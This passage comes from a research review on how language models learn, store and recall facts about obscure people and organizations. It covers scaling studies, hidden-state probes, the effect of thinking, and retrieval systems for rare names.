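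Ordinary web text can have a similar effect. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with educational web pages. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies when they made up 30% of the text or less, but learned about 80% of their facts when they made up 40%.

Longer training did not help a model with 70 million parameters whose training text was 20% biographies. It still scored close to zero after about 3,000 mentions of each of 320,000 people. The mentions of each person were about 170 million tokens apart, roughly 1/500 of the 87-billion-token limit from Chang's experiment. The two results don't conflict, because the model in Chang's experiment, OLMo-7B, is a hundred times larger, but they show that frequent mentions alone don't guarantee learning.

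Gu and colleagues explain this by a model's limited capacity. Storing one more bit about a fact reduces the model's average prediction error in proportion to how often the fact appears, but using that capacity for general text also reduces the error. Training should therefore favor the fact only if it appears often enough to give the larger reduction. This explanation assumes an ideal learner, and Gu and colleagues expect less abrupt jumps in learning on real text, where facts differ in difficulty and frequency.

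One experiment supports this explanation. Removing 44% of the 1.28 million biographies, while keeping biographies' total share of the text the same, made each remaining person appear more often. The 410-million-parameter model then went from learning almost nothing to learning about 40% of the full set. When only 37.5% were removed, it still learned almost nothing. A person can therefore fall below the threshold because the training text mentions too many other people of the same kind, even if they are mentioned at least as often as someone a model learned about from a different collection.

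### One wording or many

Many little-known companies appear mainly in copies of the same press release. Chang's experiment compared such copies with paraphrases. Identical copies produced larger gains at first, even on paraphrased test sentences, but the model lost those gains faster. For word-for-word test sentences at 500 billion tokens, the forgetting rate a was 0.25 after copies and 0.21 after paraphrases. When the comparison ended after about 2,000 steps, copies and paraphrases had led to similar levels.

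The difference is much larger when the model is tested with questions. Allen-Zhu and Li report that if every exposure to a person repeats the same six sentences in the same order, the model stores nearly as many bits, but almost none of them help it answer questions, even after training on questions about other people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that changing the order of the facts was critical and that some variety in the sentences was necessary.

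Wei and colleagues found a related effect in larger models. After training on 100 billion tokens that included only 16 identical copies of a biography, their 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail if the prompt contained the preceding part of the biography. It was much less accurate when the prompt contained only the person's name. When the number of copies was high, a model trained on paraphrases did better with the name alone than one trained on identical copies.

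These experiments all used invented entities, so applying their results to real press releases is an inference, though a plausible one. If it holds, an auditor who prompts a model with only a company's name might see little sign of details that the model would reproduce when given the opening lines of the company's press release.

### Popular facts that override rare ones

A model sometimes gets a rare fact wrong because a more common fact fits most of the prompt. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the example of "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". A model that has read "Happy New Year" far more often may complete "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

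They tested this by training models from scratch on made-up sequences of tokens. Two groups of sequences had most of their tokens in common, but a small distinguishing part determined which of two endings was correct. One group appeared between 2 and 100 times as often as the other. Zhang and colleagues then measured how often the models gave the common ending to the rare prompt, divided by how often they gave it to the prompt where it belonged. They fitted this relative error rate R with the formula

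R(P) = α · log(P / P_c)

where P is the ratio between the two groups' frequencies, and α and P_c are constants. Every tenfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount to the error rate. The rate also rose when the distinguishing part was a smaller share of the prompt, and when the model was larger. Fine-tuning, a shorter later round of training, on natural-language versions of the task produced error rates within about 8% of the formula's predictions on average.

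All the training statements were true, so bad data can't explain these errors. Zhang and colleagues also ran each prompt with and without its distinguishing words, then subtracted the model's preferences without those words from its preferences with them. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on their own test set from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training, which suggests that the models had at least some of the rare facts in their weights.

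Zhang and colleagues suggest that training compresses the representation of a rare fact into the representation of the popular one. This is a conjecture, since they measured the models' outputs and left their hidden states for future work. If the two representations have merged, a search of the model's internals may find no separate pattern for the rare entity, but if the popular fact overrides the rare one only at the output, the pattern may still be there.

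The evidence from ordinary questions is weaker. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), 40–70% of models' wrong answers were more popular than the correct ones. But if a model picked wrong answers without regard to popularity, about half would be more popular than a correct answer of average popularity, so chance could explain the lower part of that range. A more direct sign is that 20–40% of the wrong answers appeared alongside the question's entity more often than the correct answer did.

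### Split and shared names

The fragments of a rare name usually also occur in other words and names. The "rel" in "Tavrel Okumsen", for example, is also part of "barrel" and "quarrel". Training on those words could in principle disturb what the model has learned about Okumsen, or make it harder for the early layers to recognize his name.

The measured effects of tokenization are small so far. In Morand's test of writing out full names, frequency mattered more than the number of tokens. When Allen-Zhu and Li compared two tokenizers, the choice made a noticeable difference only in very small models. They attribute that difference to years such as 1991, which one tokenizer keeps whole and the other splits into digits.

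Allen-Zhu and Li's invented names also show that a model can learn to tell people apart by combinations of common parts. They built each name from three lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 names, so about 25,000 of their 10 million people share each first name. Yet the models reached 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. It is unknown whether models can do this after only ten exposures, when any damage from splitting would probably be greatest.

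Two people with the same full name are a harder case. If a prompt begins with "John Miller", the hidden state at "Miller" is the same whichever man the user means. Later words such as "the dentist from Tulsa" can distinguish the two men only in the hidden states at later tokens. If one is a senator with 10,000 mentions and the other a dentist with ten, nearly all the training on that name has been about the senator.

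In Zhang's experiments, as with the senator and the dentist, the two cases share many tokens and only a small part distinguishes them, so the results suggest that the senator's facts would often override the dentist's. But Zhang's experiments did not test people with the same name, and every person in Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies had a unique full name, so neither measured how much a famous namesake reduces what a model learns about an obscure person.

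## Do larger models close the gap?

Larger models answer more questions about little-known people and organizations, and the largest appear to have stored most of what Wikipedia's least-read pages contain. They still recall those facts less reliably than facts from popular pages, and they have very little information about people too obscure to have a page.

### Extending a line from 2022

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to handle rare facts. On Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant pretraining documents, the BLOOM models' accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size, and a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). If this trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (a quintillion) parameters to match the accuracy of humans or of a strong system trained for the task. That is more than five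 million times the size of the largest BLOOM model. The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion instead, but the published analysis gives the larger number.

Both numbers come from extrapolating far beyond the data. The BLOOM models span about two and a half powers of ten in size, and the line extends nearly seven more. The human accuracy was also an open-book score. Kandpal and colleagues found straight lines for other models and datasets too, but the size needed varied between them. The shallow slope within the BLOOM family is a more dependable finding. Extra size added little accuracy on rare facts and more on common ones. On TriviaQA questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the smallest.

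Later model families show a similar trend. Smith and colleagues asked 16 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Within the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, factual recall rose with the logarithm of model size (R² between 0.74 and 0.94). Smith and colleagues treat these fits as descriptive because each family included only three to six models.

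### Seven levels of obscurity

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026 and later revised, covers a much wider range of model sizes. Li wanted to estimate the size of closed models from the facts they recall, and needed to know how recall grows with size in models whose size is public.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Many ask for the founding year of a university, museum or sports club. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for their research subfield and one related paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions with six reference models of increasing strength. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. Li later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong recorded answer.

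Across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, or about 4.8 points for every doubling (R² = 0.91). An individual model's score still gives only a rough estimate of its size. When Li estimated size from score, the 90% prediction interval ran from about a third of the estimate to about three times it. For GPT-5.5, that range was 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

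The first version of the study had serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran it and flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. They also found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models, and his revision removed the penalty for wrong answers, which had made some scores negative. These faults matter less here because this section is about how recall changes across open models of known size, and the upward trend remained after the corrections.

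The average gain of 15.9 points conceals large differences between tiers:

| Tier | Reference model that defines it | Gain per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 7.2 points |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.4 points |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 27.5 points |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 29.7 points |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 (about 1 trillion) | 22.4 points |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size undisclosed) | 7.7 points |
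| 7 | None | 2.2 points |

Part of this pattern follows from how Li built the tiers. A fourth-tier question is one that a 235-billion-parameter model got right and a 32-billion-parameter model got wrong, so accuracy on that tier has to rise steeply somewhere around those sizes. Li's explanation is that each model stores most facts above a certain frequency and misses most of those below it, and that this cutoff is lower for larger models. Accuracy on facts of a given rarity would then follow an S-curve as models grow, staying flat at first, rising steeply, and then leveling off.

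If Li is right, Kandpal's line may be too pessimistic, because a straight line fitted to the early, flat part of an S-curve greatly overestimates the model size needed for high accuracy. But a lower cutoff still leaves a gap further down the long tail, for entities that rarely appear even in the larger model's training data.

### People with few citations

Li reports that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the subfield and one real piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Across 140 models, the average recognition rate was 7% for researchers with fewer than 100 citations and 59% for those with 10,000 or more. No researcher with fewer than 100 citations had a rate above 50%.

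Citations and a related measure, the h-index, explained only about 35% of the variation in recognition. Li suggests that the rest depends on how often the person's name appears in other text, such as tutorials for software they wrote. After controlling for citations, Li found a recognition rate of 22.6% for people with common East Asian names and 44.6% for people with uniquely spelled names. That comparison seems to include the 59 researchers whom Li's audit flagged as sharing a name with another researcher, so some of the difference may come from questions that no model could have answered with confidence.

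For organizations and places, the type of fact also matters. Among entities with articles in one to five language editions of Wikipedia, models correctly answered 30% of questions about names and 26% of questions about founding years. Among those with articles in 16 or more, the figures were 73% and 47%. Li's explanation is that every mention of a famous institution repeats its name, but few give its founding year.

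### No gain from newer models of the same size

On reasoning benchmarks, a new model often matches an older one several times its size. Li tested whether the same holds for obscure facts, using 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is compatible with no gain or with a gain of up to four points a year. Had accuracy improved at the pace seen on reasoning benchmarks, it would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

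Newer models also tend to refuse more often when unsure, and Li's revised scoring counts a refusal as a wrong answer, which could hide a real gain. But the first version, which favored refusals by penalizing wrong answers, also found no measurable trend. When Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with controls for developer and model family, the monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero. The lack of a trend was one of the few claims in the original paper that passed all their checks.

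Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so their size can be measured by total parameters or by parameters used per token. In Li's data, total parameters predicted these models' accuracy better, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This suggests that facts are spread over all the experts. But Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the counts of parameters used per token covered a narrow range, which by itself lowers R². When each measure was used to estimate model size, the typical errors differed by only about 13%.

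### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Li's scores don't distinguish between facts that are missing from the weights and facts that the model has stored but cannot produce. Calderon and colleagues try to make this distinction in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026). They call a fact "encoded" if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one where it was probably learned, and "known" if the model can answer questions about it without that context.

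They drew 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, including one about the Scottish band Love and Money. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the bassist's name appears and had it continue. In a second version, they followed the same text with a direct question about the bassist. To test knowledge, they asked four short questions without the text. Two asked, in different wordings, which bassist formed the band, and the other two named the bassist and asked for the band.

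The models gave eight responses to each question. With c correct responses and i incorrect ones, the question's grade is

g = c / (c + i)

A fact counts as encoded if g is above 0.5 on at least one of the two encoding tasks, and as known if g is above 0.5 on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues ran the four questions both with and without thinking, which is the text a model writes to work through a question before it answers. They ran the encoding tasks only without thinking, because a model might otherwise have deduced a fact it had never stored.

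Of the 13 models tested, GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. They still failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking. Among the smaller Gemma 3 models, added size improved encoding much more than recall. The share of facts that were not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share that were encoded but not recalled grew, reaching as much as 40% without thinking.

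The comparison most relevant to obscure entities is between facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and facts from the least-viewed fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro:

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 points |
| Known without thinking, if encoded | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 points |
| Known with thinking, if encoded | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 points |

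The second and third rows count only encoded facts. Of all the facts from little-read pages, Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded 5.5%, and it had encoded another 35% but could not recall them without thinking. Missing facts therefore explain only about one in seven of its failures without thinking on these pages. Thinking added 20.1 points on little-read pages and 11.3 on popular ones, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

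The definitions make recall look harder than storage because encoding requires success on one of two tasks, while knowledge requires success on all four questions. If a model passed each question independently 96% of the time for popular facts and 89% for rare ones, it would pass all four for about 85% of the popular facts and 63% of the rare ones, close to the observed rates. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, so the true difference per question is probably larger than seven percentage points, but still likely smaller than 21.

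The encoding test could also count good guesses as stored facts. The prompts had a median length of 100 words, and a strong model can infer a lot from that much text. Calderon and colleagues tried to choose facts that the text does not reveal. The smallest Gemma model failed on 85% of them, which suggests that the text alone is rarely enough for a weak model, but this doesn't show how often a model like Gemini 3 Pro could guess correctly.

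The results with thinking are the best support for the encoding test. Among facts that a model did not know at first, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded ones but only 5–20% of the others. If the test measured only skill at guessing from context, we would have less reason to expect such a large difference on questions without that context.

Recall also depended on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when the question followed the order of the article and 74% when the question reversed it. When the models chose from four options, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones. The models could recognize the link between the band and the bassist in either direction, even when they could not produce the band's name.

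### Why thinking helps with simple questions

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps a model recall facts such as who played bass in a band, even though such questions have no steps to work through. They tested three models that can answer with thinking on or off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question and measuring how often at least one was right. Thinking raised this rate however many answers they sampled, and in some cases nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B. Thinking helped no more on questions labeled as complex than on simple ones.

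One reason is extra computation. A hidden state passes through a fixed number of layers, but each additional token gives the model another pass through them, and later tokens can use the results of earlier passes. To isolate this effect, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it matched the original thinking in length. The model's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with the filler, compared with about 28% with its own thinking. More filler helped up to about 2,000 tokens, after which accuracy on this set declined.

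The other reason is that recalling related facts makes the right answer easier to reach. Without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and got the tenth one right. Gekhman and colleagues collected the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model then got the tenth king right, but it gave another wrong name when supplied with meaningless text of similar length. Across both question sets, the facts helped considerably more than the meaningless text.

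This second effect can also do harm, because the model may invent the related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the model's thinking was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Question difficulty could explain some of this difference, since hard questions would produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

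Thinking may therefore help least with the most obscure people. If the weights hold little about a person, the model has few related facts to recall and is more likely to invent some. Li's results fit this prediction. Thinking added an average of 2.3 points across the 30 models he tested with and without it, and the benefit peaked in the third and fourth tiers and disappeared in the seventh. The effect varied widely by model. Thinking raised the score of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 1.6-trillion-parameter model, from 16.5% to 46.4% on the sixth tier, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score by 11 points. Li attributes most of the declines to models refusing more often when thinking.

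Current models may not make the best use of thinking either. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that four reasoning models do not by default produce their best reasoning for recall, and that further training can teach models to recall more of the knowledge they have stored.

### Answers that a model never produces

A model's hidden states can provide evidence that it stores a fact even when no prompt produces the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters with what a linear probe could read from their hidden states. They used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label and a book's author.

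For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it was missing, and paired every correct answer with every incorrect one. They defined the model's knowledge of the fact as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

The score can be based on the model's output probabilities, such as the probability it gives to an answer, or to the word "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. A probe can also compute the score from the model's hidden state after it has processed the question and a candidate answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on questions outside the test set, mostly ones the model could answer.

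One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The correct answer ranked higher in three of eight pairs by probability and in all eight by the probe.

The probe's average K was higher than that of the best outside score for every model and relation. The relative difference averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The share was 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

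Ranking answers to the same question avoids a weakness of many probes for truth, which may detect only whether the model is recalling anything about the subject. But the result depends on comparing the probe with three outside scores, and a better prompt might have reduced the difference. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the model could produce such hidden facts in the right context. Either way, the model had stored more than its answers revealed. *Inside-Out* does not separate popular entities from rare ones, so it can't show whether more is hidden about the rare ones.

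*LUMOS* (2026) traces facts from training data to answers, including facts about rare entities. On multiple-choice questions about entities that appeared only once in the corpus, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.6% and a 32-billion-parameter model scored 68.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. For the smaller model, linear probes also outperformed answers about these entities by a large margin compared with the study's other results. The paper attributes this margin to failed recall and reports that it narrows in larger models.

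A score of 53.6% after one mention is surprising, given how quickly the effect of a single mention faded in Chang's experiment. The two results may be compatible, because a model needs a much weaker memory to recognize an answer among four than to produce it, and it can rule out some options from the name alone. Counts can also miss mentions that use another name, so an entity counted once may have appeared more often. The scores therefore suggest that a model can retain something about a very rare entity, but they overstate how often it has stored the fact being tested.

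### Rare pages and obscure people

Calderon and colleagues find that the best models have stored almost everything they were tested on, but Li finds that even very large models fail on minor researchers. The results differ mainly because the two studies mean different things by "rare." Calderon and colleagues test subjects from Wikipedia, and even those in the least-viewed fifth have an article with a summary of at least 50 words. Developers tend to favor Wikipedia when they assemble pretraining text, and other websites copy it, so a page that few people visit may still appear many times in the training data. Calderon and colleagues describe the facts in Wikipedia as relatively prominent. A computer scientist with 30 citations probably has no Wikipedia page and appears mostly in author lists and bibliographies, which reveal little about what the person did.

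The effect of thinking supports the same conclusion. Thinking recovered many facts that a model had encoded and few that it had not. If the models had stored most of the answers in Li's seventh tier but failed to recall them, thinking should have helped there, and on average it did not. The most likely explanation is that when the best models miss a fact about an entity with a Wikipedia page, they have usually stored it but failed to recall it, while facts about much more obscure people are often missing from the weights. This is an inference from two tests with different questions and scoring. Neither study counts how often each fact appears in the models' pretraining text, so the number of mentions at which the main problem changes from missing facts to failed recall is unknown.

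### What a failed answer shows about storage

What we can infer from a failed answer therefore depends on how well documented the subject is. If Gemini 3 Pro can't say who founded a small museum that has a Wikipedia page, it has probably stored the fact anyway. If it can't identify a local official who appears in a handful of documents, it is more plausible, though not certain, that it never stored the fact.

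We can infer even less about what a model has stored from a refusal. On Li's fifth tier, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 also scored lower overall, at 51.1% compared with 72.6%. Li thinks most of this difference probably comes from the newer model's refusal policy, but he can't verify what that model has stored.

An auditor can learn more by making recall easier in steps: letting the model think, then offering several possible answers, then supplying the opening of a document that contains the fact. Success at any step is evidence that the model has stored the fact, provided it does clearly worse on invented entities, for which it can only guess. Repeated failure makes storage less likely but can't rule it out, since some answers that a probe ranked first never appeared in 1,000 sampled responses.

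A search of hidden states may also miss facts that the model has stored. Calderon's encoding test supplies about 100 words of the original article, while an auditor may have only the entity's name. If the name alone does not trigger recall, the auditor will not see the fact. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages, but that figure does not estimate how often a search based on names would succeed. The recall test, where the rate was 63.3%, is closer to the auditor's situation, though its questions also contain more than a name.

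## What does retrieval change?

A model may fail on a question about a little-known company because its weights lack the fact or because it can't recall a fact it has stored. Retrieval avoids both problems by using a separate program to find text about the company and add it to the model's input. When the program finds the right text, models do about as well on rare entities as on famous ones, but it does so less often for rare names.

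### From question to answer

A typical retrieval system works in four steps.

1. *Query.* The system turns the user's question into a search query. In simple systems the query is the question itself, while a model with a search tool writes its own.
2. *Ranking.* A program called a retriever scores every passage in a collection, such as Wikipedia cut into short pieces, and ranks the passages by score.
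3. *Insertion.* The system adds the top few passages to the model's input, usually before the question.
4. *Answer.* The model reads the passages and the question together and writes an answer.

Retrievers come in two main types. BM25, a standard keyword method, rewards a passage for containing words from the query, gives more weight to words that few passages contain, and adjusts for the passage's length. A dense retriever uses neural networks to turn the query q and each passage p into vectors, and scores how well they match:

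f(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here E_Q and E_P are the networks for queries and passages. A dense retriever can match "spouse" with "married to", which BM25 can't. But for the question "Where was Tavrel Okumsen born?", BM25 gives "Okumsen" a very high weight because the name is rare, while a dense retriever needs a vector that distinguishes Okumsen from everyone else.

### Supplying the right paragraph

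Kandpal and colleagues tested reading and searching separately. To test reading, they gave GPT-Neo models each question from Natural Questions along with the 300 words surrounding the answer on the correct Wikipedia page. Accuracy rose sharply, especially on facts with few relevant pretraining documents. Like the human annotators, the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, the reverse of the usual trend.

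Kandpal and colleagues then used BM25 to retrieve three Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The models were more accurate with these paragraphs than without them, however many relevant pretraining documents a fact had. The gain was again largest for rare facts, on which accuracy was no longer low. But BM25 found the answer somewhat less often when a fact had few relevant pretraining documents, so some dependence on rarity remained. Kandpal and colleagues plot both results but don't give a number for how much the dependence weakened. Both experiments also rely on Wikipedia, so their results don't apply to entities it doesn't cover.

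### Retrieving only when it helps

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues gave models a single Wikipedia paragraph with each PopQA question. Paragraphs chosen by Contriever, a dense retriever, raised GPT-3's accuracy by seven percentage points. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo with Contriever outperformed GPT-3 without retrieval. For popular subjects, retrieval helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

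Adding a paragraph retrieved by Contriever corrected a wrong answer from GPT-3 on 17% of the questions and turned a right answer wrong on 10%. The paragraph contained the right answer in 88% of the cases where GPT-3's answer was corrected, but in only 14% of the cases where it became wrong. Combined with the results for the other questions, these figures imply that retrieval raised accuracy from about 51% to 84% when the paragraph contained the answer and lowered it from about 22% to 10% when it did not.

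Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed adaptive retrieval, which retrieves only when the subject's Wikipedia page views fall below a threshold. They set a separate threshold for each type of question, chosen to maximize accuracy on a development set. The best version used Contriever for less popular subjects and had GPT-3 write its own background passage for the rest. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. A perfect rule for choosing between GPT-3's unaided answers and its answers with Contriever would have scored 51%.

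Adaptive retrieval also cut the cost of running GPT-3 by up to half. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less from it because they recalled so few facts reliably that they needed retrieval for almost every question.

Unhelpful text still lowers newer models' accuracy, though they often decline to answer rather than answer wrongly. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, took TriviaQA questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer unaided and added one document to each. With a relevant document, the model answered 90.4% correctly. With a document on a similar topic that did not support the answer, it answered 8.5% correctly and declined to answer 61.8%. The base version of the model, which has not had the later training that turns it into an assistant, still answered 79.5% correctly with the unhelpful document. The assistant version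 kept most of its accuracy when the input contained one relevant document and three unhelpful ones, answering 82.6% correctly.

### Retrievers do worse on rare names too

Dense retrievers learn from text, so they can have the same bias toward popular entities as language models. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* using EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from Wikidata facts, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" They measured how often a retriever's top 20 passages included the answer. The dense retriever DPR beat BM25 by 80.1% to 64.4% on Natural Questions but lost by 49.7% to 72.0% on EntityQuestions.

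The gap between DPR and BM25 was especially large for people. DPR found the answer for 25.4% of birthplace questions, compared with 75.3% for BM25. For questions about an organization's headquarters, DPR found 70.0% and BM25 found 85.0%. DPR did well on the most common entities and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to frequency.

DPR improved on rare names without seeing them in training. Sciavolino and colleagues trained it further on birthplace questions about other people, whose names shared no tokens with those in the test, and its score rose from 25.4% to 73.9%. Updating only the passage network raised the score to 72.8%, while updating only the question network raised it to 45.4%. Before this training, the vectors for passages that answered birthplace questions were close together, which made it hard to pick out the right person's passage.

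*Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) still lists less common entities as a weakness of dense retrievers, but better training can reduce this weakness. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, retrained Contriever on synthetic questions about less popular Wikipedia subjects. They kept a question only if another network could reconstruct its text from Contriever's vector, on the theory that such questions are easier to learn. For PopQA's rarest group, the new retriever's top ten passages included the answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for BM25 and 52.3% for the original Contriever.

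Some of this gain probably comes from training on the question format, because the synthetic questions were built much like PopQA's. Retraining Contriever on a random selection of them raised its score to 66.8%, and the reconstruction test accounts for the other 7.7 points.

Better retrieval also improved the final answers. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on PopQA for the rarest group (entity frequencies of 10 to 100) and the most common group (above 10,000).

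| Retriever | Rarest | Most common | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 50.3% | 27.6 points |
| BM25 | 30.5% | 42.6% | 12.1 points |
| Contriever | 29.7% | 52.7% | 23.0 points |
| RPDR | 41.4% | 52.1% | 10.7 points |

RPDR narrowed the gap between common and rare entities almost entirely by improving answers about rare ones, whereas BM25 narrowed it partly by making answers about common ones worse. RPDR's advantage over BM25 was much smaller on EntityQuestions, where GPT-3.5 answered 36.4% of questions about the rarest group correctly with RPDR and 35.9% with BM25.

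RPDR still does poorly on names with unusual characters or structures, such as "Ern Noskó". Zhang and colleagues recommend keyword search for such names, which accounted for 72% of the failures they reviewed. Using a classifier to choose between RPDR and BM25 for each question raised the result from 74.5% to 79.1%.

### Models that run their own searches

Many current models can search repeatedly and revise their queries. Pengpun and colleagues gave this ability to Qwen3-VL models, which process text and images, for their task of matching names to Wikipedia articles. They required at least one search and allowed up to 20 rounds.

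For the 8-billion-parameter model with thinking, a dense retriever raised accuracy by 3.8 points overall, to 87.9%, and by 18.8 points for the 5% of entities with articles in the fewest languages. Thinking without retrieval made no significant difference on rare entities.

When the model answered without thinking, searching with BM25 raised its accuracy on those same rare entities by 12.6 points but lowered its overall accuracy by 4.9 points. Pengpun and colleagues suggest that the model filled its input with search results it could not sort through. This did more harm on questions about common entities, which the model could often already answer without searching.

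Even the best system had an error rate of 31.1% for entities in the rarest 5% on at least one of 15 measures, compared with 8.4% for the rest. In 72% of all its errors, no search had returned the correct entity, although every entity had an English Wikipedia article. No study found so far tests frontier models with live web search on entities sorted by rarity, so the size of their remaining gap is unknown.

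### The same weights but different hidden states

Retrieval changes only the hidden states that a model computes for the current input, not its weights. If a model has learned nothing about Okumsen, a retrieved paragraph lets it answer one user's question, but it needs the paragraph again to answer the next user's. Because tokens can't attend to later ones, the paragraph can affect the hidden states for "Okumsen" only where the name appears after it, such as in a question placed at the end of the prompt.

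Context can supply attributes of an entity that the weights don't contain. The probes in *Slot Machines* read traits from inputs such as "Alice is tall", and pretraining could not have taught the model whether this Alice is tall. This is good evidence that a description can make a trait readable at an entity's tokens, but Alice is a familiar name that the model can easily process.

*SUIT* (2025), a paper on editing the facts stored in a model's weights, measures how far context moves a name's representation. It changes either the name or the opening phrase, for example from "In the news article" to "During the committee meeting", and compares the values inside the MLP at the name's last token. In the directions that vary most between entities, changing the name moved the values by an average squared distance of 18.1, compared with 2.8 for changing the phrase. The names were not chosen for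 rarity, and these phrases reveal nothing about the entity. A paragraph describing the entity might have a much larger effect, particularly if the model doesn't know the name.

Yeh and Li measured how whole documents change the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, rather than at the name. Compared with using no document, relevant documents moved the final layer's hidden state only a little, while random documents moved it a long way. They infer that relevant documents often fail to influence the model enough on questions it can't answer unaided. But a relevant document enabled Gemma 3 27B to answer 65.2% of such questions on TriviaQA, so a small movement can be enough to produce the right answer. They also judged distance mainly from plots that reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

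A model can also use a retrieved answer without adding much to the name's representation. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models, Llama-2 7B and Phi-2, on about 1,200 prompts about known facts, with and without a passage written by GPT-4. Without the passage, blocking attention from the final token to the name reduced the answer's probability by 20–25%. With the passage, the reduction was less than 5%, because the models took more of the answer directly from the passage. A correct answer after retrieval is therefore weak evidence that the name now has a richer representation.

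The words describing an entity don't necessarily encode its name either. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), models generally could not reproduce an entity's name when they could attend only to the words around it. They succeeded with a description only if it was factually correct and closely associated with the entity. This suggests that the weights must already contain the association, which is unlikely for an obscure entity.

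No experiment found so far compares the hidden states of an unfamiliar name with and without a description of the entity.

### A bare name and a described name

An internal search can therefore detect different things when the input is a bare name and when a paragraph of description precedes the name. Anything a probe detects about the entity from the bare name must come from the weights, including guesses based on the name's spelling. If a description comes first, the probe may only be detecting the content of that description. For example, if the description includes the word "trustworthy", a probe for favorable attitudes may respond to that word whether or not training has made the model favor the company.

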